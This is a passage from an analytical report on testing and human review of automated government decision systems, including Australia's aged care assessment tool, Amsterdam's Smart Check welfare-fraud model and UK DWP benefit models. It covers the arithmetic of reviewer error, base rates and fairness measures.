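Human reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose a program produces 10,000 outputs, of which 8 per cent, or 800, are wrong. Reviewers check every output and correct 30 per cent of the wrong ones, or 240, leaving 560. They also wrongly overturn 4 per cent of the 9,200 correct outputs, which adds 368 errors. The agency ends up with 928 wrong decisions, compared with 800 without review.

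The result depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right outputs that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e·d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

The program gets 8 per cent of its outputs wrong. Reviewers correct 30 per cent of those errors, which is 2.4 per cent of all outputs (0.08 × 0.30), but they also wrongly overturn 4 per cent of the correct outputs, which is about 3.7 per cent of all outputs (0.92 × 0.04). Review helps only if more than half of the overrides are right, and these reviewers got 240 of 608 right, or 39 per cent. To break even, they would have to catch 46 per cent of the program's errors or wrongly overturn only 2.6 per cent of its correct outputs.

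Better software makes the condition harder to meet. If only 2 per cent of 10,000 outputs are wrong, there are 200 errors to find. Reviewers who overturn 4 per cent of the 9,800 right outputs create 392 new errors, so they would add more errors than they removed even if they caught all 200. This is a numerical counterpart to Bainbridge's irony, because the more accurate the software is, the more easily a careless reviewer can make its results worse.

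An agency can do better by choosing which outputs its reviewers check. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 outputs are refusals, and these contain 600 of the 800 errors. If the same reviewers check only the refusals, they correct 180 errors and wrongly overturn 96 of the 2,400 correct refusals, so total errors fall from 800 to 716. The reviewers are no more skilful than before and check less than a third as many outputs, but they do better because one refusal in five is wrong, compared with 8% of all outputs.

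The formula counts every error equally, which an agency may not want to do. If each correction saves somebody's home and each new error costs the treasury $200, review could be worthwhile even if it raises the total number of errors. The formula also treats every override as simply right or wrong. In a system with several levels of support, a reviewer may spot that a level is too low and replace it with one that is too high.

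### Australia's aged care assessments

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, the aged care program mentioned earlier, has no reviewer of this kind because the government removed assessors' power to override it. One algorithm sets a person's funding for help at home, and another sets their priority in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's *aged care single assessment system* says the tool uses a "rules-based algorithm", so people wrote its rules. The eight funding levels range from about $10,700 to $78,100 a year. An error of one level can cost a person $5,300 to $20,000 a year, according to an expert commentary from April 2026, Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

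The assessor's judgement still matters in interviewing the older person and then in drawing up a support plan. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) explains that assessors can also approve some services, but only within the limits the algorithm has set.

The health department defends this design on grounds of consistency, saying that aged care funding is limited and a standard method allocates it equitably. The argument deserves weight, because overrides bring back the differences between officials that make asylum and disability decisions depend on who hears the case. Overrides in aged care would probably mostly increase support, since few families complain about receiving too much. People with persistent children or a generous assessor might then move ahead of people with neither. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June, according to HeadTopics'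 *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

The claim about limited money is open to dispute. HeadTopics reports that a crossbench MP, Rebekha Sharkie, told Parliament the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year. The minister, Sam Rae, attributed the underspending to providers that couldn't expand fast enough. Whether or not money is limited, consistency is valuable only if the standard is good.

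Nobody has published evidence that the standard is good. The Hindustan Times commentary says the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, record the care they turn out to need, and check whether that care produces good results. There is no public sign that the government did this. Instead, experts looked at people's answers and estimated how much support each person would need. The tool also combines 11 questionnaires, whose errors can add up. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at it becoming a prescriptive algorithm.

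About 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment by April. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of some requests: 92 decisions were confirmed, 132 were changed or set aside, 215 requests were withdrawn, and 102 had no legal standing. So reviewers changed 59 per cent of the 224 decisions they ruled on. That rate can't be applied to all assessments, because people who think they have been badly treated are much more likely to ask for a review. Some of the withdrawn requests may also have had merit, since the commentary describes the process as cumbersome and stressful, and older people who are ill may give up. Still, human reviewers often reached a different answer, which assessors had no power to do at the start.

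In February, independent MP Monique Ryan asked in Parliament whether the reforms were just "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Twenty-one federal politicians signed a letter asking for human oversight, according to Aged Care Guide. In April, the Australian Human Rights Commission called human oversight essential, along with transparency and review (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

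The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had failed to carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, on explaining automated decisions and on having a body to audit them (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). He called the tool a "technological black box". The department had released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he wasn't yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. He wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent" (quoted by Orange City Life). This weakens the department's main argument, which is that the tool is fair and consistent.

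The department replied that it ran 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and used more than 200,000 completed assessments to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* adds that he thought the government's public statements had suggested they concerned the current version.

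The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or estimate how often people got the wrong level. His report includes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who was told to expect a wait of ten to eleven months, but one complaint can't show how common such cases are. Several politicians have compared the aged care tool to Robodebt, but the comparison is only partly fair. The government explained and checked little in both cases, but nobody yet knows how accurate the aged care tool is.

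One of Anderson's ten recommendations was a law that would let a human decision-maker replace the algorithm's result if it was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. This is reasonable, but no one can say whether overrides would reduce errors overall without knowing how often the tool is wrong and how often assessors would be right to depart from it. The Ombudsman also found that the department hadn't checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications they were supposed to have. An assessor without them may be a poor judge of when the algorithm has failed, so the department would need to fix this before it relied on overrides.

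The department only "noted" the recommendation. It pointed to a narrower arrangement, announced in July, under which assessors can refer a complex case to the department. Anderson doubted that this was enough. A single team that hears every referral can apply one standard, so it would be more consistent than thousands of assessors overriding the tool on their own. But the team has to be willing to disagree with the algorithm, and it has to be quick, because a woman whose illness is progressing can't wait long. The government also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and has promised an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year.

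A bill from the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, would go further. It would let assessors change the tool's result, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026). A Senate committee has since recommended changing the law immediately to allow overrides.

### What a reviewer needs

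At a minimum, human reviewers need the power to override the system. The software must allow the override as well as the law, as the Australian payment cancellations showed. The agency must also be willing to hear that its system is wrong, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) argues in discussing an immigration case.

Agencies often automate to save time, so they are tempted to cut the time reviewers need. An official who must clear 200 files in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, checking 10,000 outputs a month takes 2,500 hours, or about 17 full-time staff. If 3,000 of those outputs are refusals, checking only the refusals takes about five staff. In Australia, about 113,000 people were waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit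 Office. An extra check for everyone could lengthen that queue, which is another reason to concentrate on the cases where errors are most likely or most harmful.

Extra time is little help to reviewers who have only the information the program used. Allegheny's staff caught wrong scores because they knew about the call and the family. The official reviewing Ruth's case needs her payslip, and preferably her own account. Asking reviewers for a provisional decision before showing them the output also helps, because they form a view before the software can influence it. Green cites experiments in which this improved results. It takes more work than a quick confirmation because the official has to reach a decision independently.

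Incentives can make human oversight ineffective. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written explanation and a supervisor's signature, most people will learn to agree. Officials can also blame the program for a mistake if they followed it, but not if they overrode it. Such rules don't always prevent overrides, since Allegheny's staff overrode some scores despite needing approval, and requiring reasons may prevent careless ones. An agency could even out the burden by also requiring brief reasons for a random sample of agreements.

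Finally, the agency has to check whether the overrides are correct. It could mix in files whose correct answer it already knows, some with wrong outputs and some with right ones, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto baggage scans to test screeners. It could then measure how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. It can't learn either from the number of overrides alone. The agency in the arithmetic example could truthfully report that its officials had stepped in 608 times, which might reassure the public even though the officials had added 128 errors.

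## What testing can establish before and during use

An agency can test its software as well as its reviewers, and it can start before anyone's income depends on the result. Validation means gathering evidence that a system does what its owners claim, for the purpose and the people they use it on. Amsterdam is an unusually complete example. In 2019 the city's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and it later gave journalists several versions of the model along with test results. Lighthouse Reports published its own analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the project from plan to pilot.

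### Stating the claim and choosing what to predict

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first look. It would select cases for investigation but would not refuse anyone welfare.

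Validation starts with a claim specific enough to be proven false. The city claimed that the model would send fewer applicants to investigators, that a larger share of those applications would contain errors, and that it would outperform caseworkers without bias against vulnerable groups. It also projected €2.4 million in annual savings and said up to 125 people would avoid debt collection. Each claim can fail separately. For example, a model that flags twice as many people may well find more errors, but it would not reduce the number of investigations.

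The team then chose to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", so a high score did not mean that the applicant had probably committed fraud. It could instead have predicted fraud, which requires proof of intent, or any incorrect application, which includes honest mistakes.

The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a contribution from each fact about a case, so staff can see how much each one raised or lowered the score. It used 15 data points, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The design showed how the model reached a score, but not whether the score was right. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee,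 2026) makes the same point about a hiring model that reveals which facts lowered an applicant's score. The employer still has to show that those facts are evidence of her character.

### What past investigations can teach a model

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. Each had a label for whether the case had deserved investigation, and the model learned to reproduce these labels. The city admitted that staff had interpreted this question subjectively. If they had judged migrants more harshly, the model would learn to do the same. Scoring a model against staff judgements can also show only that it imitates staff, not that it outperforms them, because a model that agrees with them every time gets a perfect score.

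Records of past investigations also cover only the people officials chose to look at, much as court records show only what released defendants did. The training files contained little about people nobody had suspected. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the wider population.

The best remedy is to check a random sample of applications, including ones that look unremarkable. An agency needs such a sample anyway to find out whether its model does better than random selection. But random checks burden honest applicants. If 3 per cent of applicants commit fraud, checking 1,000 at random exposes about 30 fraudsters and puts about 970 other people under suspicion. An agency can reduce that burden by asking for payslips instead of visiting people's homes, though it will then miss some of what an investigator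 would find.

Some outcomes don't have this problem. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a model that predicts which child maintenance arrangements are about to break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The records show whether each parent paid, even if no official was watching. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* gives the department's estimate that the project keeps 715 more cases a month out of arrears. Because caseworkers change the outcome when they step in, the most reliable way to check such an estimate is to leave a random group of flagged cases to the ordinary process and compare the results.

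### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 5 per cent are incorrect. Its model flags 80 per cent of the incorrect claims and 10 per cent of the correct ones. That is 4,000 of the 5,000 incorrect claims and 9,500 of the 95,000 correct ones, or 13,500 in all. The model's precision, the share of flagged claims that are incorrect, is 4,000 out of 13,500, or about 30 per cent.

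The agency could truthfully say that its model catches four in five incorrect claims and clears nine in ten correct ones. Yet seven in ten of the people it flags have done nothing wrong, because correct claims outnumber incorrect ones by 19 to 1. The same model does much better or worse if the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Incorrect claims | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
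| 50% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 89% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 9,500 | 30% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 9,900 | 7.5% |

If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of incorrect claims that the model flags and *f* the share of correct claims that it flags, then

precision = *s·b* / (*s·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*))

The top row shows the danger of training and testing a model on past investigations. If half of those cases are incorrect, the model looks excellent on them but can flag far too many people when it is used on ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports suspects that something like this happened with Smart Check, whose cut-off turned out to be too low for live use.

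An agency can raise the cut-off for flagging a claim. Suppose the model then flags only 50 per cent of incorrect claims and 2 per cent of correct ones. If 5 per cent of 100,000 claims are incorrect, it flags 2,500 incorrect claims and 1,900 correct ones. Precision rises to 57 per cent, but half of the incorrect claims go unflagged.

Random selection is a lower standard for comparison. If the agency picked 13,500 claims at random, about 5 per cent would be incorrect, so a claim the model flags is roughly six times as likely to be incorrect as one picked at random. If only 1 per cent of all claims were incorrect, that ratio would rise to 7.5, even though 12 of every 13 people the model flagged would be innocent. If an agency reports only how much better its model is than chance, the public cannot tell how many honest people will be flagged.

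### Testing by group on new applications

A model can do well on its training files by picking up their quirks, and files held back from the same set share those quirks, so the team has to test it on cases from outside that set. Amsterdam ran the first version of Smart Check on applications from between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This is close to a silent run, in which the software runs alongside officials but nobody acts on its output.

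The city compared the false positive share, the proportion of everyone in a group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted needless investigations to fall equally on each group. The model was instead about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, even though nationality had been left out of the data. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

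Whether the first model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants depends partly on the measure. According to Lighthouse Reports, among people who did not deserve investigation, the model flagged 43.9 per cent of non-Dutch applicants, compared with 25.9 per cent of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong more often about Dutch applicants (39.6 per cent) than non-Dutch ones (33.3 per cent).

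The two results can both hold because the groups had different base rates. The published figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch cases were labelled as worth investigating, against 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. An invented example shows why no adjustment removes the conflict. Two groups each submit 10,000 claims, of which 20 per cent are incorrect in group A and 10 per cent in group B. A model flags 80 per cent of the incorrect claims and 10 per cent of the correct ones in both groups, so its error rates are equal. In group A it flags 1,600 incorrect claims and 800 correct ones, a precision of 67 per cent. In group B it flags 800 incorrect claims and 900 correct ones, a precision of 47 per cent.

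People in group B can complain that a flag against them is usually a mistake. To raise their precision to 67 per cent without missing more incorrect claims, the agency would have to cut the wrong flags in group B from 900 to 400. It would then flag 4.4 per cent of the correct claims in group B and still 10 per cent in group A, so honest people in group A would have the complaint. If *p* is precision, the formula above can be rearranged as

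*f* = *s* · *b*/(1 − *b*) · (1 − *p*)/*p*

When two groups have the same *s* and *p* but a different *b*, their *f* must also differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a related result for risk scores in 2017, and Mukundan and colleagues conclude that passing one such measure isn't enough to certify a system as fair. Someone has to choose which inequality matters most and defend that choice.

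The mathematics rules out perfect equality on all the measures at once. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in arguing that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another, because better data about one group might reduce every kind of error the model makes about it. The base rates also came from past investigations, so nobody knows how much of the gap between 60 and 47 per cent reflected the applicants and how much reflected the officials who had judged them.

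To correct the first model, the team changed how much each old case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest. This almost closed the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationals. In internal tests, the reweighted model also appeared 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

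The correction widened the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also increased the disadvantage for full-time parents, whom the model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city did not notice the effect on parents because its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that fixing the average for migrants could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off.

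Testing can measure bias across only a few combined characteristics before the groups become too small. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations. If an agency tests 1,600 applications, it has an average of 50 for each combination. If it flags 7 per cent of them, each combination has three or four flags on average, which is too few to measure bias.

### The live pilot

A silent run doesn't show how applicants and staff will behave once the output has consequences, so a limited live pilot normally comes next. Amsterdam ran one despite objections from its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates. City staff had presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and the council's criticism led them to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for the project to end, because the experiment affected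 citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

The base-rate arithmetic gives this objection some support. At a base rate of 3 per cent, the invented model above would be wrong about four in five of the people it flagged. Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud, so the true base rate was probably above 3 per cent. But no test result could have answered the objection about rights. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Elected councillors learned of it only in March 2023, after the city had worked on it for years.

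The pilot ran in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. (The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, a machine-translated entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, dates it from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August.) One official checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

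Smart Check failed both of the city's criteria. It increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and it was hardly more likely than caseworkers to pick out applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others.

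The city's comparison of the model with caseworkers is open to doubt. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application that the model scored. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. If that is right, the city was comparing different applicants from different periods. It would have learned more by randomly assigning applications to the model or a caseworker, as the Colorado trial did with families, or by having both assess every application independently.

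The pilot may also have been too small to settle the question of bias. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 122 women and 100 men. Women would then have been wrongly flagged 22 per cent more often, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine even if the model treated both sexes alike. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of that size, the city would have needed about 5,000 applications. The counts of women and men in this example are invented, and the real ones may have given clearer evidence. But the example helps explain why Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said afterwards that the city couldn't "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

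De Koning and others on the team wanted to keep testing and refining for perhaps another year, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias.

People who have worked on a system for four years will usually see a bad result as a reason to build another version. An agency should therefore decide beforehand what result would end the project. It could commit in writing to stopping if, say, fewer than 40 per cent of the flagged applications contained an error, or if the model's rate of wrongly flagging women was more than 20 per cent higher than the caseworkers' rate. It should also calculate how many applications it needs to distinguish such a result from chance, and publish the criteria and the sample size before the pilot starts.

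Publishing a pilot's outcome matters too. Amsterdam's entry in the register marks Smart Check as out of use, but it still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including that the model assesses applications better than a member of staff and treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after Groot Wassink ended the project.

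### Two readings of the same result

On one reading, testing worked in Amsterdam, because the city made a claim that could be tested, measured it, and stopped when it failed. The system had processed fewer than 1,600 people, and the city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. By contrast, Robodebt ran for four years, and the Dutch tax authority's risk model caused harm before any regulator ruled on it. There would be far fewer scandals if every agency tested as Amsterdam did.

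On the other reading, the pilot showed that even careful work fails. The team had used an explainable model, run bias tests, assessed the effect on human rights and consulted the people affected. De Zwart acknowledges all of this but still calls the project "fundamentally a bad idea" because it used data about past behaviour to judge what people would do. He asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

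The first reading is right about the process, though stopping depended on one politician's judgement, and another official might have granted the extra year. The second reading draws too much from a single project. Raising the cut-off would have fixed part of the failure, and nobody has shown that a model trained on a proper random sample would fail in the same way. But the pilot gives good reason to distrust results from earlier stages of testing. Smart Check had passed its bias test and beaten the caseworkers on old applications before it failed on live ones, so an agency that had stopped testing before the pilot would have launched it in good faith.

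After stopping the model, the city went back to caseworkers, who had shown a bias against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that going back to them was itself a decision. If the right standard is equal treatment, the city was right to stop the model but should have reformed the caseworkers' process as well. If the model had to do better than the caseworkers, the city needed the side-by-side comparison, which it may not have had.

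### The British benefit models

DWP reached a different decision about a model it already runs at scale. People who apply for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The model scores these requests for fraud risk, and officials decide whether to pay the ones it rates as high-risk. After Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning, the department told the committee it would publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 had found significant disparities on every characteristic it examined, including age, disability and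 nationality.

To monitor its fraud model, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) mixes some low-risk requests for Universal Credit advances into the ones it sends to officials, which lets it learn about fraud that the model misses. It doesn't tell officials which requests the model picked or how it scored them, so the scores can't sway their decisions. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the first published assessment, reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample.

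That ratio alone does not show how many flagged requests come from honest claimants, because that depends on how common fraud is. If 1 per cent of requests are fraudulent, about 3 per cent of those flagged by a model 2.9 times as good as chance will be fraudulent. If 10 per cent are, the figure is 29 per cent. DWP withheld the scale of the model's use from *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its December 2025 entry in a government transparency register. It did tell the committee that officials had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests in three years because of the model, saving less than £5 million. The department credits its fraud controls as a whole with preventing much larger losses. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, puts the number of requests the model scores at roughly a million a year, so the model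 leads to the refusal of roughly one request in 400.

The 2025 assessment compares each group with a reference group on how often the model referred people and how often an official then refused the advance. The department counts a referral as correct if the official refused.

| Group (compared with) | Referred | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
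| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

The department is satisfied when the two ratios move together, as they do for the youngest group. They clearly don't for people aged 55 to 65, whom the model referred almost three times as often and whose referrals were much more likely to be wrong. The figures for nationality show how fairness measures can conflict. A referral was about equally likely to be correct for UK and non-UK nationals, so the model was fair by precision. But it wrongly referred more than twice as large a share of non-UK nationals as of UK nationals, which made it unfair by Amsterdam's measure.

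A refusal is also an official's judgement, not proof of fraud. If officials were quicker to doubt foreign documents, their refusals would make the model look right about non-UK nationals. Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that the department could measure, because too few of the people referred had answered its equality questions. The ratios for illness come from a claim-form question that doesn't match the legal definition of disability.

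DWP concluded that there was "minimal concern" about discrimination, kept the model running and promised to retrain it. Amsterdam had stopped Smart Check with a gap of 22 per cent between women and men in wrongful flags, while the British gap between nationalities was at least 127 per cent. One reason to treat the cases differently is that an honest person whom the British model refers typically waits one extra day for her money, whereas Amsterdam's investigators could turn up at her door. Another is that, before it used the model, DWP required every claimant to attend an appointment before it paid an advance. In August 2026 the body that protects EU citizens' rights in the UK closed its enquiry into possible discrimination by nationality without further action (IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026)). DWP retrains the model if performance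 falls significantly or an assessment finds disparities, and the assessment found several, but the department has not said how large a gap would make it switch the model off.

In November 2026 the department confirmed that it was testing another model on live claims, this time to select existing Universal Credit claims for a full review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will make all the decisions and that reviews have already saved £1.7 billion. It also quotes research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error. That figure is a useful baseline for the trial. If 22 per cent of the claims the new model selects contain errors, it has added almost nothing, but at 40 per cent there would be far fewer needless reviews for each error found.

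Sarah Healey, the department's top civil servant, said that it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. Her assurance would mean more if the department published the performance it expects. The department argues that some selection criteria must stay confidential, which is fair because people who knew them could evade them. But publishing the model's precision and its rate of wrongful flags among disabled people would not help anyone cheat the system.

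### Language models and agents

A model like Smart Check gives one number per case, which testers can compare with what an investigator finds. A language model that summarises a file can be wrong in many ways at once, so testers first have to define what counts as an error. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns a "possible drug reaction" in a medical note into a "drug allergy". The summary is fluent and nearly accurate, but a doctor would act on it differently. They cite a test by Williams and colleagues (2025) of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency department visits. It found invented content in 42 per cent and relevant omissions in 47 per cent, though the likely harm was low on average. Newer models may well do better, but an agency would still have to test for omissions separately.

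Tests also have to include the people who will use the system. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026), 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Those with a language model identified the relevant conditions less often than those who used their ordinary sources, although the models did well when researchers tested them alone. Users left out facts, and the models misinterpreted what users wrote. A benefits chatbot that passes a legal exam could fail in the same way if a claimant doesn't mention that her sister has moved into the flat because she doesn't know it matters.

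Test results can also go out of date suddenly, because a supplier may replace the model behind a product, or a manager may reword its instructions, leaving the agency with an untested system. An agency that still relies on the old results makes the same mistake as the department that cited trials of earlier versions of Australia's aged care tool. It should fix the version in its contract, or rerun a set of test cases after every change. Running each case several times would also show whether the same file gets the same answer each time.

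Agents are language models that carry out a task in several steps, such as searching a database, filling in a form and sending a letter. Errors can build up across these steps. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, completes only 82 per cent of cases without a mistake. Developers usually test agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,304 benchmark papers for realistic public-sector tasks, linked together as they are in an office, with results reported for cost and fairness as well as success. They found no benchmark that met all the criteria.

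A language model helped sort the papers, so individual classifications may be wrong. The study also did not consider whether it is feasible to build a benchmark that meets every criterion. Even an ideal benchmark could only narrow an agency's choice of products, because it would not contain the agency's own forms, claimants or out-of-date housing records.

### What vendors report about their own products

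Most agencies buy their AI systems, and the first evidence they see is the vendor's. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form on which vendors answer 23 open questions for American state and local governments. They read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Twenty-one of the forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor had tested its product on a publicly available dataset. Twenty-two forms got the lowest possible score on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images".

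The vendors' motives were understandable, because the completed forms are public and searchable, and competitors as well as customers can read a frank account of a product's failures. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form, and some answered the question about performance by reporting how much staff time their product saved. The agencies share some responsibility, since the coalition behind the form mainly checks whether vendors have filled it in. A city official said they didn't care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem.

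Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms are still useful for starting a conversation, and some of the agencies responded to vague answers by asking better questions. That seems right for a first meeting. Before buying a system, an agency should give the vendor a few hundred of the agency's own closed cases, with the outcomes removed, and score the answers itself. A vendor may honestly report 90 per cent accuracy, but that figure may be a poor guide to how the system would perform in a town where half of the claimants are seasonal workers.

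### The validity case

Mukundan and colleagues propose that regulators ask for a more demanding kind of evidence, which they call a validity case. The institution that wants to rely on a system has to write down each claim about people that its decisions depend on and provide evidence for each one. The evidence has to support what the institution takes the output to mean (construct validity), the relationship it asserts within the setting it studied (internal validity), and the application to the people and workplace where it will use the system (external validity).

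The first of these matters most, because some doubts about what the data mean don't go away with more data. If officials investigated cleaners more often than accountants, as in the earlier example, the agency could not tell from another million files of the same kind whether cleaners hide more income. It needs a different kind of evidence, such as a random sample, or it has to make a weaker claim.

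An assessor then reaches one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too thin, the institution must gather more evidence, narrow the use or wait. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may proceed with that use only. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions. Mukundan and colleagues want the standard of evidence set before testing where possible, with input from the affected communities. The case must also name who can switch the system off and which changes, such as a new model or a new group of claimants, require fresh tests.

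Using this procedure early might have saved Amsterdam some time. An assessor who asked in 2021 what "investigation-worthy" meant would have learned that staff had interpreted it subjectively, and could have sent the project back before any reweighting. If the department tested the British advances model this way, it could probably claim only that the model is better than chance at finding requests that officials go on to refuse. It could not infer that a person with a high score is likely to be a fraudster.

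The proposal has not been tried, and Mukundan and colleagues admit that a completed template proves nothing by itself. Smart Check had a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and several approvals. The proposal also sets no general threshold for accuracy, so two assessors could disagree about the same evidence. Its main advantage over Smart Check's assessments is that it attaches a consequence to each finding, which makes it harder for an agency to record a problem and continue anyway.

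Mukundan and colleagues add that human procedures need equivalent scrutiny, so Amsterdam also needs a validity case for its caseworkers' decisions. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

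## Explanation, appeal and compensation when a decision is wrong

A system that gets 98 per cent of a million decisions right still gets 20,000 wrong. Testing can show an agency roughly how many mistakes to expect, but not which people they will affect. Reviewers will also miss some mistakes, so even an agency that tests its software well needs a way to remedy wrong decisions. A remedy can be a correction, back payment, compensation or an apology.

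American law gives people notice and a hearing before an agency acts against them. Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation weakens both. A vague notice discourages some people from asking for a hearing, and those who do ask don't know what to argue. Hearing officers also tend to presume the computer is right. An expert could explain how the program went wrong, but courts decide whether the law requires one by weighing the cost against the benefit, a test the Supreme Court set in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

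Citron thinks this test works badly for software. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to trace a fault that cost one claimant $3,000. That looks like a waste of money in her hearing, but if the same fault took $3,000 from each of 2,000 people, they lost $6 million in total, and nobody adds up that total in a single hearing. Citron therefore wants agencies to build systems that record the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, which the benefits systems of Colorado and Texas did not do. She would also make hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result.

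### What a wronged person needs

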